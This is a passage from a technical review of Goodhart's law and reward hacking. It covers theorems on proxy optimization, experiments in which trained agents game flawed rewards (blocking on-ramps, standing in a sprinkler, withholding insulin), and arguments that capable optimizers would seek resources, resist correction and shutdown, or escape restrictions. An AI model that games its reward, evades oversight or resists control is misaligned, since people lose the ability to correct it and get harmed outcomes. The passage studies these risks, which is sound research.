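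Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for reducing their significance to the minimum. This is plausible, but it makes most of the argument for harm depend on a judgement about values. Theorem 1 shows only that the omitted features fall to their limits, and Actual Balance is the further claim that this is worse than what we have. That judgement is easy when the omitted feature is breathable air and much harder when it is something like the significance of research.

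Actual Balance also doesn't measure how bad the result is. The condition depends only on how true utility ranks states, which Neth counts as an advantage because people can accept it without believing in a precise scale of value. But a ranking can't distinguish a catastrophe from a slight decline. Starting from (3, 3), the loss is 1.75 if V is x + y, and about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 if V is the bounded version. The theorems also don't specify how long the decline would take. Neth defines the size of the loss as today's true utility minus its final value, but that definition requires a precise scale of value.

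### Free improvements and mutual dependence

In an online discussion of the model, one critic called what happens to the omitted features unsurprising and the result perhaps misleading. The critic thought the model ruled out efficiency gains and deals that benefit everyone. For example, someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason can move to the bed and be better off in every way, and a mediator who prevents a war helps both sides. Another participant replied that increasing anything of value always uses some resources in practice, since even computation takes energy, but that trades can still benefit everyone if they use few resources and produce large gains.

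The model leaves more room for such gains than the critic allowed. The state in which someone sleeps on the floor doesn't use the whole budget, and neither does (2, 2), from which both features could rise to 3.32 with no sacrifice. Theorem 1 describes what happens after an optimizer has used up all such improvements.

However, the model does rule out cases in which one feature helps to produce another. Suppose that x is economic output, y is the health of the workforce, and output can never exceed health by more than one point. Maximizing x from (3, 3) then leads to about (3.74, 2.74), where V is 6.47, higher than at the start. The optimizer keeps the workers fairly healthy because output depends on their health. Many real features support each other like this, so Theorem 1 probably exaggerates what an optimizer would sacrifice while it depends on the people it affects. If it no longer needed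 workers, nothing in the proxy would protect their health.

### Dropping a term from a reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a shared budget, whereas Skalse and colleagues ask more generally what a designer can leave out of a reward. They consider a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms that earns more reward than another is never worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

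Their rule of thumb is that a designer can leave things out as long as the omitted things together are no more important than any single thing that remains. Treating unequal things as equal can also fail. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, that reward is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic and the bedroom, which are worth only 2.5 together.

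Even the reward for two rooms is safe only if the robot cannot randomize which rooms it cleans. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time earns an average reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1. If the robot can randomize, the earlier theorem about all stochastic policies applies, and almost every simplified reward is hackable.

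A hackable reward makes harm possible, but Skalse and colleagues stress that it is far from a guarantee of hacking. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic has no reason to avoid the other rooms and might clean them all. But if its battery is limited and the attic can always be slightly cleaner, each minute it spends in the kitchen lowers its reward. The stronger conclusion that optimization will reliably sacrifice whatever the proxy omits therefore requires a shared budget, such as the battery.

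### When optimizing a proxy is acceptable

Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) argues that neglecting a possible value completely can be the right choice. For example, a robot can go to a left or a right square, with a third square between them, and only one of the outer squares earns reward. The robot thinks there is a 50.1 per cent chance that it is the left one, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed to this policy before learning which square was more likely, because alternating between the two wastes turns in the middle.

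Armstrong concludes that people need not unduly fear optimization of a proxy under four conditions:

- The system maximizes an average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking the likeliest one.
- The ideal function is among the candidates, and its probability isn't unfairly low.
- The candidates are on a common scale, so that one doesn't dominate merely because its numbers are larger.
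- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the system takes them into account.

He thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure, since proxies tend to be too simple and a system that favours simple functions will give the ideal one a low probability. A proxy that omits a value, like the one in Neth's example, is an extreme case, because the ideal function isn't a candidate at all.

Neth's example can show how much probability the machine must give to beauty mattering in order to protect it. Suppose that the machine starts at (3, 3), gives probability p to the function x + y and the rest to x alone, and maximizes the weighted average of the two. If p is below about 5 per cent, the machine still reduces beauty to zero. At 10 per cent V ends at 5.05, at 25 per cent it ends at exactly 6, its starting value, and at 50 per cent it ends at 6.47. A token probability therefore doesn't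 protect beauty, though the designer doesn't have to be certain that beauty matters.

The gradual improvement is possible because the trade-off between x and y is rounded, so each extra point of x reduces beauty by more than the last. Armstrong points out that when the trade-off is a straight line, a small difference in probability can switch the outcome from one extreme to the other, as it does for the robot with two squares. He suspects that people fear the results of Goodhart's law partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both, which is also the intuition behind Actual Balance.

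### The power premise

Most of these losses are avoidable if somebody notices the decline and stops the machine. In the example that starts at (2, 2), stopping at the peak leaves V at 6 instead of 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer who regularly updates the proxy can keep improving the world if the proxy covers the features that matter most at the time, the machine doesn't waste resources, and the world changes slowly compared with the updates. Neth suggests stopping whenever things get worse, but points out that this may be hard to detect because the omitted features are often the ones that people can't measure. These remedies also assume that the machine will let people intervene.

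Writers who argue that AI could cause catastrophe usually reject that assumption by adding the premise that a sufficiently capable optimizer will harm people by taking and keeping resources they need. Energy, money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire them. Writers on AI risk call these *convergent instrumental goals*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) connects this idea to Goodhart's law, arguing that strong optimization favours resisting control mechanisms because they rule out some high-scoring courses of action. It expects a strongly optimized agent to fail by pursuing misaligned goals and resisting correction.

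The power premise gives a reason to think a real system could come to resemble the machine in the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine can change every feature of the world and that nobody opposes it. The power premise also makes Actual Balance more plausible. If a machine rearranges the world for its own purposes, the number of pebbles on a beach is about as likely to rise as to fall. But people work constantly to keep food, housing and safety at their present levels, so a machine that took the land and energy for something else would almost certainly lower them. If it had enough resources to manage without human workers, it would have no need to keep them healthy.

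However, support for the premise is mostly informal. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet rigorously established that power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a narrower result. An agent can either pursue a final goal, which pays a large reward M but then commits it to a very long stay in an ordinary state, or remain in an intermediate state that is useful only as a step toward the goal. If the proxy pays M/20 per step in the intermediate state, staying there forever can earn more than pursuing the goal. For example, an agent that could reach the goal once every 1,000 steps would average M/1,000 per step by pursuing it, a fiftieth of what it would earn by staying.

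A small mistake about the value of a means can thus make an agent abandon its goal. But an agent that stays in the intermediate state forever has only failed to do its job, which is closer to wasted effort than to catastrophe. It harms people if it holds on to something they need and is capable enough to keep it when they object, but the proof establishes neither condition.

### Why the tail theorems cannot simply be added

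Kwa and colleagues suggested that competition for limited resources could push true utility below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this competition, but their model has no base policy, probabilities or KL penalty. The machine goes to the highest score it can reach, however far that is from where it began.

A divergence budget would stop it much earlier. If a base policy produces outcomes around (3, 3), and y is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, lowering the average of y to zero would take at least 450 nats of divergence. A budget of 5 nats can lower the average by at most 0.32.

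Neth's example also lacks a heavy tail. The proxy is x and true utility is x + y, so the error X equals −y and is largest where y, the omitted feature, is lowest. Once the budget is used up and x is greater than y, each extra point of x lowers y by more than a point, so Cov(V, U) is negative and further optimization lowers V. Competition for resources is one way to produce the dependence between error and utility that harm requires. But y can't fall below zero, so the error can't rise above zero and the score can't exceed 4.25. Allowing y to fall without limit would give the error a long tail, but the budget would still keep the score below 4.33, so the theorems about unbounded scores would still not apply.

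Combining the two would require assuming a base policy that already seizes resources on rare occasions and a proxy that scores those occasions far above everything else. Optimization within a small divergence budget could then make these seizures much more common, as it did with the one-in-a-million disaster. A high enough score for the outcomes in which the system takes what people need would be sufficient, even without a heavy tail.

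## Evidence from trained systems: stalled, or worse than the start?

A proxy that rewards rare seizures of power is so far hypothetical, but researchers have trained many systems against flawed scores and measured what happened to the true goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has claimed that over-optimized goals end up worse than if people had done nothing. To support that claim, the results would have to show the true goal falling below its starting level, not just below its peak.

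If the proxy's error is independent of true utility, reweighting outputs by score alone can't push average true utility below its starting level. A system that ends up below that level therefore probably has errors that depend on true utility, whether or not they are heavy-tailed.

### A reward model in place of people

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as true utility. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized language models against the proxies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n (drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score). They shifted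 the gold scores so that the starting model averaged zero.

With both methods the gold score rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and larger proxies have a smaller β. Both curves rise from zero, peak and then fall below zero. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence at the peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The table gives the gold score as a percentage of its peak.

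| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0 | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0 |
| 16 | −800% | −155% |

A real language model has finitely many possible outputs, so its gold score has a minimum. The curves must therefore stop fitting at some point, although Gao and colleagues read the β term as an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization. They describe the fall from the peak but don't say whether any score dropped below zero.

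The evidence is good for the region around the peak. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports choosing the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirming its prediction up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Going far beyond the peak with best-of-n takes a lot of compute. If the gold score peaks at n = 100, the formula implies that it returns to zero at about 5 million samples per question.

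In one of the paper's examples, the harm from a lower gold score is a silly answer. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice out of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a remark about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and out of 30,000, it was one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. Scores on single questions are noisy like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

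Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not help. At any given divergence, penalized runs had the same gold score as unpenalized ones, so the penalty worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that more capable systems exploit the same flaws more. But it comes from only two small models, and Gao and colleagues expected that their scaling laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

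Retraining the proxy on fresh data delays the fall in the true score. Under some simplifying assumptions, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" calculates that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds β·d·ln k to the final score. On the paper's curve, this multiplies the KL divergence at which the score returns to zero by k², so three rounds would allow nine times the divergence.

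### Later work on the same curve

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao's reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic. Discouraging long answers, a common exploit, did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. GPT-4 compared each answer with one written by a person, so a falling win rate shows that the model declined from its peak, but does not by itself show that it ended up worse than it started.

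*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* is the largest recent repeat of Gao's experiment. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It tested each proxy on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n and exponential tilting. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy.

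They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which gold scores are normal with standard deviation σ. With a budget of K nats and M comparisons, no policy can gain more than

σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only 37 per cent.

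In this model, if the proxy is the best estimate of the gold score that the data allow, any policy's average gold score equals its average proxy score. Optimizing further than the data can support is then wasteful, but raising the proxy score can't lower the gold score. A decline like Gao's therefore requires a proxy that overrates the answers it ranks highest. The experiments report the best gain over the base policy for each proxy, so they don't show whether heavier optimization would have taken the gold score below its starting value.

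### How often true reward falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often true reward declines when nobody designs the proxy to fail. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They blended the second into the first in steps to create proxies ranging from nearly right to unrelated, then trained agents on each proxy with increasing intensity. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

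This percentage depends on the mixture of worlds and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often developers' proxies fail. It counts drops from the peak, which can end above or below the start. In the example that Karwowski and colleagues plot, training starts from an agent that acts at random, so a return to the start would give an agent that wanders about. Heavy tails can't explain any of the declines, because every reward in these worlds lies between −5 and 1.

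Their explanation is geometric. An agent can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy each increase in a fixed direction through it. Training that starts inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once training reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

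In the same picture, the true reward can also end below where it started. Suppose an agent has only two coordinates, a and b. The proxy is b and the true reward is b/2 − a, so their directions are 63 degrees apart. The possible agents form a triangle with corners at (3, 1), (−3, 0.1) and (0, −1). Training starts at (0, 0), where the true reward is 0, and first moves to (0, 0.55), where it is 0.275. Training then moves along the upper edge to (3, 1), where the true reward is −2.5.

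Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it halts training when further changes in behaviour gain too little proxy reward. In their worlds the rule prevented every decline, but often by stopping too early. In the preprint (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the type and size of the world.

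### Light tails in two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret because they included one outlier and had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The Hill estimator, a standard statistic for heavy tails, was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. For a true Pareto tail, 0.20 would mean an index of 5. Kwa and colleagues judged these results consistent with a light tail, and gave more weight to the results for Llama's text because a chatbot is a more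 reasonable base policy than random tokens.

But sampling gives little information about the far tail. In the Pareto example for Theorem 1, outputs scoring above a million had an original probability of one in 10^18, so a sample of 16,000 sequences would almost certainly include none.

They therefore also searched for high-scoring text directly, using a method others developed to find inputs that bypass a chatbot's safety training. The best sequence, the string mentioned earlier, scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary text. A policy could produce it one time in a hundred with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. They put the resulting gain in average score at about 0.03, though the two scores they give imply 0.019. If the score were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by more than five standard deviations.

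The best exploit they found was thus extremely improbable and hardly worth using. But they point out that there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and neither method explored the range of probabilities between one in 16,000 and e^(−1340). A moderately rare kind of text with a very high score could exist there. They also measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. They consider it strong because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed score only if true utility had a heavy tail that cancelled it.

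### Why did the gold scores fall?

Kwa and colleagues had to reconcile these measurements with the fall in Gao's gold scores, because by Theorem 4 optimization keeps helping when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. Their main explanation is that the error depends on true utility. In a footnote, they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if the open models do not, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

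Gao and colleagues had reasoned similarly. They showed that if the gold score and the noise are normal and independent, the gold score must keep rising with the proxy score. Since it didn't, they attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart.

Another possibility is that the error is light-tailed and independent but lumpy. Let V and the error be standard normal, except that one output in 10,000, regardless of its quality, gets 10 extra points of error. Among outputs that score at least 4, V averages 2.1. Among those that score at least 6, it averages only 0.3, because most of them are ordinary outputs that got the extra points. Among those that score at least 14, the average is back up to 2.2. Theorem 4 describes the limit, but an experiment that stopped at a threshold of 6 would look like over-optimization.

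A decline from the peak is therefore compatible with dependent, heavy-tailed or lumpy errors. A fall below the starting level would be better evidence that the errors are dependent.

### Ending below the base policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, contains the clearest results of that kind. For each of five settings, they chose a base policy and a proxy that correlated with the true reward under that policy, then trained on the proxy alone.

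The first setting is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic flowing while everyone on the ramp waits indefinitely. The second is a pandemic simulator, where the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political consequences of some decisions. The third simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy gives them insulin, and the proxy favors saving money on insulin over the patients' health. The fourth is a small grid world where a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The fifth is RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

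The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
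| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy ended well below the base policy, and the diabetes and traffic results were many times worse than that starting point. This supports Sohl-Dickstein's claim for these settings, but they are not a random sample. An earlier study had already used the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators as examples of reward hacking, and the tomato world comes from a set of safety tests.

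The RLHF result bears on the dispute about Gao's curves. The true score ended far below its starting point, so the small reward model's errors were probably related to true quality, as Kwa and colleagues suspected in Gao's case. This inference isn't certain, because reinforcement learning doesn't weight outputs by score alone and can drift into bad text for other reasons. The larger reward model is also an imperfect measure of true quality. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

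None of these experiments shows a measured heavy-tailed error causing large-scale harm. Kwa and colleagues measured tails but did not train anything against the reward models. Gao's team and Laidlaw's trained systems and recorded how far the true score fell, but they did not estimate the tails of the errors, and the only people harmed were simulated drivers and patients. Part of this gap looks easy to fill. Where a gold model defines the true score, each answer's error is the difference between its proxy and gold scores on a common scale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions, over a million in all, with both scores. That is enough to estimate the tail of the error, at least down to about one in a million, and how it varies with quality.

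### Guaranteeing a result above the start

In all five settings, a penalty for leaving the base policy prevented most or all of the damage. But a KL penalty on actions, as in RLHF, gave almost no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes simulators. Giving a patient slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, yet over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in how often the policy reaches each situation. This is equivalent to penalizing changes in answers for a chatbot that answers a single question, but not for a system that takes many steps with tools.

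They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of (P/Q − 1)² under the base policy Q. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. Their theorem is that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r)·(gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

For the proof, the proxy can be written as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². Any gain in the proxy above √(1 − r²) · √χ² must therefore come from the true reward.

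Suppose r is 0.9 and scores are normally distributed. A policy that keeps the top fifth of outputs is guaranteed to gain at least 0.59 standard deviations of true reward, and one that keeps the top tenth at least 0.50. For the top hundredth, the formula gives a lower bound of −1.9, so it doesn't guarantee any gain.

The theorem assumes only that both rewards have finite variance, not that errors are independent or light-tailed. It therefore covers the Pareto error of index 3, where a policy can raise the score by 150 points with a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. The same policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out. The probability of the one-in-a-million disaster can rise to 1.2 per cent under a KL limit of 0.1, but only to about 0.03 per cent under a chi-squared limit of 0.1.

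The penalized results in the table are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't measure true reward can't choose the strength that way. The theorem suggests a strength based on r instead, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. But r is hard to estimate when the worst outputs are rare, because a developer whose sample misses them will get both the correlation and the standard deviation of the true reward wrong.

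## How the theorems are used in arguments about AI risk

Kwa and colleagues use their theorems to draw conclusions about RLHF, a training method. They argue that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does with flawed reward models. They also point out that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors, which would make reward hacking more likely even with the penalty. Their impact statement describes the subject as "a possible failure mode of reward misspecification in RLHF", and they don't mention extinction.

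The argument about RLHF's success depends on their suspicion that errors are related to true utility, not on heavy tails, since the two reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Without independence, the penalty doesn't guarantee a gain, so something else must be contributing to that success. It may simply be that better answers tend to score higher under the base policy. Under the covariance condition, a little optimization then raises true utility, and the penalty keeps the amount of optimization small.

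Kwa and colleagues describe the utility of the high-scoring policies in three ways. In the abstract, it is no higher than the base model's. In the introduction, it is "undetermined". In the conclusion, the policies earn "no actual reward", which means only that they gain nothing over the base model, because the base model's utility is set to zero. Someone who reads only the conclusion could think that training turns a good system into a worthless one.

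El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest more broadly that alignment may be significantly harder than expected, because heavy tails appear in language, networks and economics. They illustrate the harm with recommender systems that critics blame for spreading misinformation, polarization and anger.

### What later works take from the theorems

Several technical papers cite *Catastrophic Goodhart*, including those by Dandapanthula and colleagues and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, as well as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). Works that link to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* include a survey of AI safety research, an introductory text on reward misspecification and two projects on systems that deliberately optimize less hard. These citations and links show who knows the result, but not what anyone infers from it.

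The table covers three works that use a result about tails for a specific purpose. One of them, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), studies when proxies for human values fail badly.

| Work | Tail result it uses | What it takes from the result | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Kwa and colleagues | The score can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small | Evidence that a KL penalty is not a sufficient safeguard |
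| *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* | Kwa and colleagues | Under some conditions, "catastrophic Goodhart" is likely in RLHF | Summary of the result, with no claim of harm |
| *Take Goodhart Seriously* | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi | Strong optimization of a flawed proxy can do harm, even unlimited harm | Support for a claim of catastrophe |

No prominent argument for AI catastrophe appears to use the theorems of Kwa and colleagues. The only work in the table that argues for catastrophe takes its mathematics from other papers on tails.

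Zhang and colleagues define catastrophic Goodhart by the proxy score alone. Suppose that the proxy is perfect and that true utility has a heavy tail, as trading profits might. By Theorem 1, some policies very close to the base policy then have extremely high true utility, and Zhang's definition would count this excellent result as catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues warn that removing such a tail can also do damage. For example, if a trading agent's rewards have upper and lower limits, it has no incentive to avoid making a huge loss ten times larger.

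The summary of Kwa and colleagues' theorems in "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" is nearly accurate, but the theorems prove only that bad policies exist. "Likely" is a judgement that Kwa and colleagues add in their discussion. A few sentences later, the review also uses "catastrophic" for the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which can push true utility below any given level. A reader could easily think the word means the same thing in both places.

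*Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of online posts, uses "catastrophic Goodhart" in another sense, for the hypothesis that optimizing a flawed goal hard enough would kill everyone.

### From tail results to loss of control

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops early. The objective is also only a proxy for what developers want. They treat these two gaps as a single error, and expect it to have a heavier tail than the goal because it can grow in the many directions that the proxy does not constrain. They conclude that strong optimization plausibly becomes harmful by default, at a point nobody can predict.

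In their view, convergent instrumental goals such as self-preservation then lead to an irreversible loss of control. They suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the capacity of models.

The mathematics supports a weaker claim than this, because the true value can fall below its starting level only if the proxy's error depends on the goal, whether or not the error is heavy-tailed.

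Maier, Maier and David also apply the results to whole models instead of single outputs. They imagine selecting the highest-scoring models from all those that training could produce. The starting level is then the average quality of those possible models, so losing the entire gain would leave the developer with a typical trained model.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about self-preservation and control, which would be just as worrying if the proxy's error had a light tail. The experiments cited in support, in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or avoid shutdown, also concern that claim.

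### A hypothesis about extinction

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine a much stronger claim, which they call "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". Its weak version is that almost any goal people could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. Even if this is true, extinction may not follow, because real systems may never optimize that hard. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization is enough to cause extinction. Kovarik et al. take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

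A representative argument that optimizing a flawed proxy leads to catastrophe starts from the premise that people can't fully specify what they value, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of basic physics. On this argument, an AI with a mis-specified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Extreme disruption would kill people, who need their bodies and their environment to survive. The AI might also kill them first, to stop them from objecting.

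Anyone making the argument also has to explain why people couldn't just restrict the AI. Kovarik and his co-authors describe a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to carry out its instructions, build a helper or upload a copy of itself, rub out the chalk, or use some method nobody foresaw. They also doubt that repeatedly updating the goal is a complete solution, because an AI trained continuously on human feedback is in effect maximizing human approval over the long term.

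### Can the theorems test the hypothesis?

The main contribution of Kovarik and colleagues is a list of conditions that a formal model must meet before it can test this argument. In their example, a model with a stationary Moon can't test the claim that a rocket will miss because the Moon moves, however precise the model is in other ways. The table applies their conditions to the setting of the tail theorems.

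| Condition on the model | Setting of the tail theorems |
|---|---|
| Its designers tried to represent the phenomenon reasonably accurately | Met for RLHF training, but not for extinction |
| The things people care about are not basic elements of the model | Not met: every output simply has a true utility V |
| The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything | Not met: a language model can only add tokens to a text |
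| Some outcomes represent human extinction | Not met: someone could attach the label to a very low V, but nothing else in the model would correspond to it |
| The agent has at least one way around restrictions: other agents, copies of itself, restrictions that it can physically reach, or events its designer did not foresee | Met weakly at best: the designer doesn't know the error X, but the agent can't tamper with the KL penalty |
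| Experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | Mostly met: the optimum is an exponential tilt whenever it exists |

The last condition makes proofs possible, and Kovarik and colleagues don't require it of a model used only for experiments. The theorems meet it but fail most of the others. Kovarik and colleagues would expect this, since each of the other conditions makes a model harder to analyse. They infer that current scientific methods might be unable to detect a real risk of extinction. An online introduction to *Extinction Risks from AI* adds that, even if the hypothesis were true, researchers in AI and computer science would probably not have found evidence of the risk with their usual methods.

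A proof that optimization leaves true utility at its starting level is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis. Theorem 4, in which light-tailed errors lead to unlimited gains, has the same setting and fails the same conditions, so a sceptic can't use it as evidence against the hypothesis either.

Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers could divide the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. The tail theorems might help with the part about restrictions, because a KL penalty restricts what a system may become. The resemblance is limited, because the robot gets around the chalk circle by acting on the world, whereas the policies of Theorem 1 comply with the restriction, since the KL penalty for rare extreme outputs is very small. These policies also behave like the base policy nearly all the time, while the AI in the extinction argument transforms its surroundings.

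### Catastrophe from competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem that does predict catastrophe, and their proof doesn't use tails. True reward lies between −1 and 1, and they compare two reference points. One is the best result a policy can achieve with no information about its environment or what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there. The other is the result of an extremely capable agent optimizing an arbitrary goal. They expect this to be much worse, since such an agent would rearrange the world without regard to people.

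The theorem concerns how much the proxy must convey about people's preferences. To keep a highly capable agent's average true reward above a safety threshold, the proxy needs at least

D/p

bits of information. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one whose probability is the value of optimizing an arbitrary goal (plus half its standard deviation). The factor 1/p is there because the agent can't bring about most outcomes, so the proxy has to be right about a great many of them.

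Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary goal has a value of 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. Collecting that many would be expensive but feasible, at about 13 times the 300,000 in the largest recent repeat of Gao's experiment.

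Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But D grows only logarithmically as the arbitrary goal gets worse. If the goal's value falls from a thousandth to a millionth, D rises from 4 bits to 9. For D to reach one terabyte, the value would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. An extension treats similar outcomes as equally good, but people's preferences probably generalize more widely than that.

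They also prove that limited optimization can help if a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some penalty strength give a better result than the starting point, provided that some of those policies are better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and it is consistent with the covariance condition.

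### From zero gain to catastrophe

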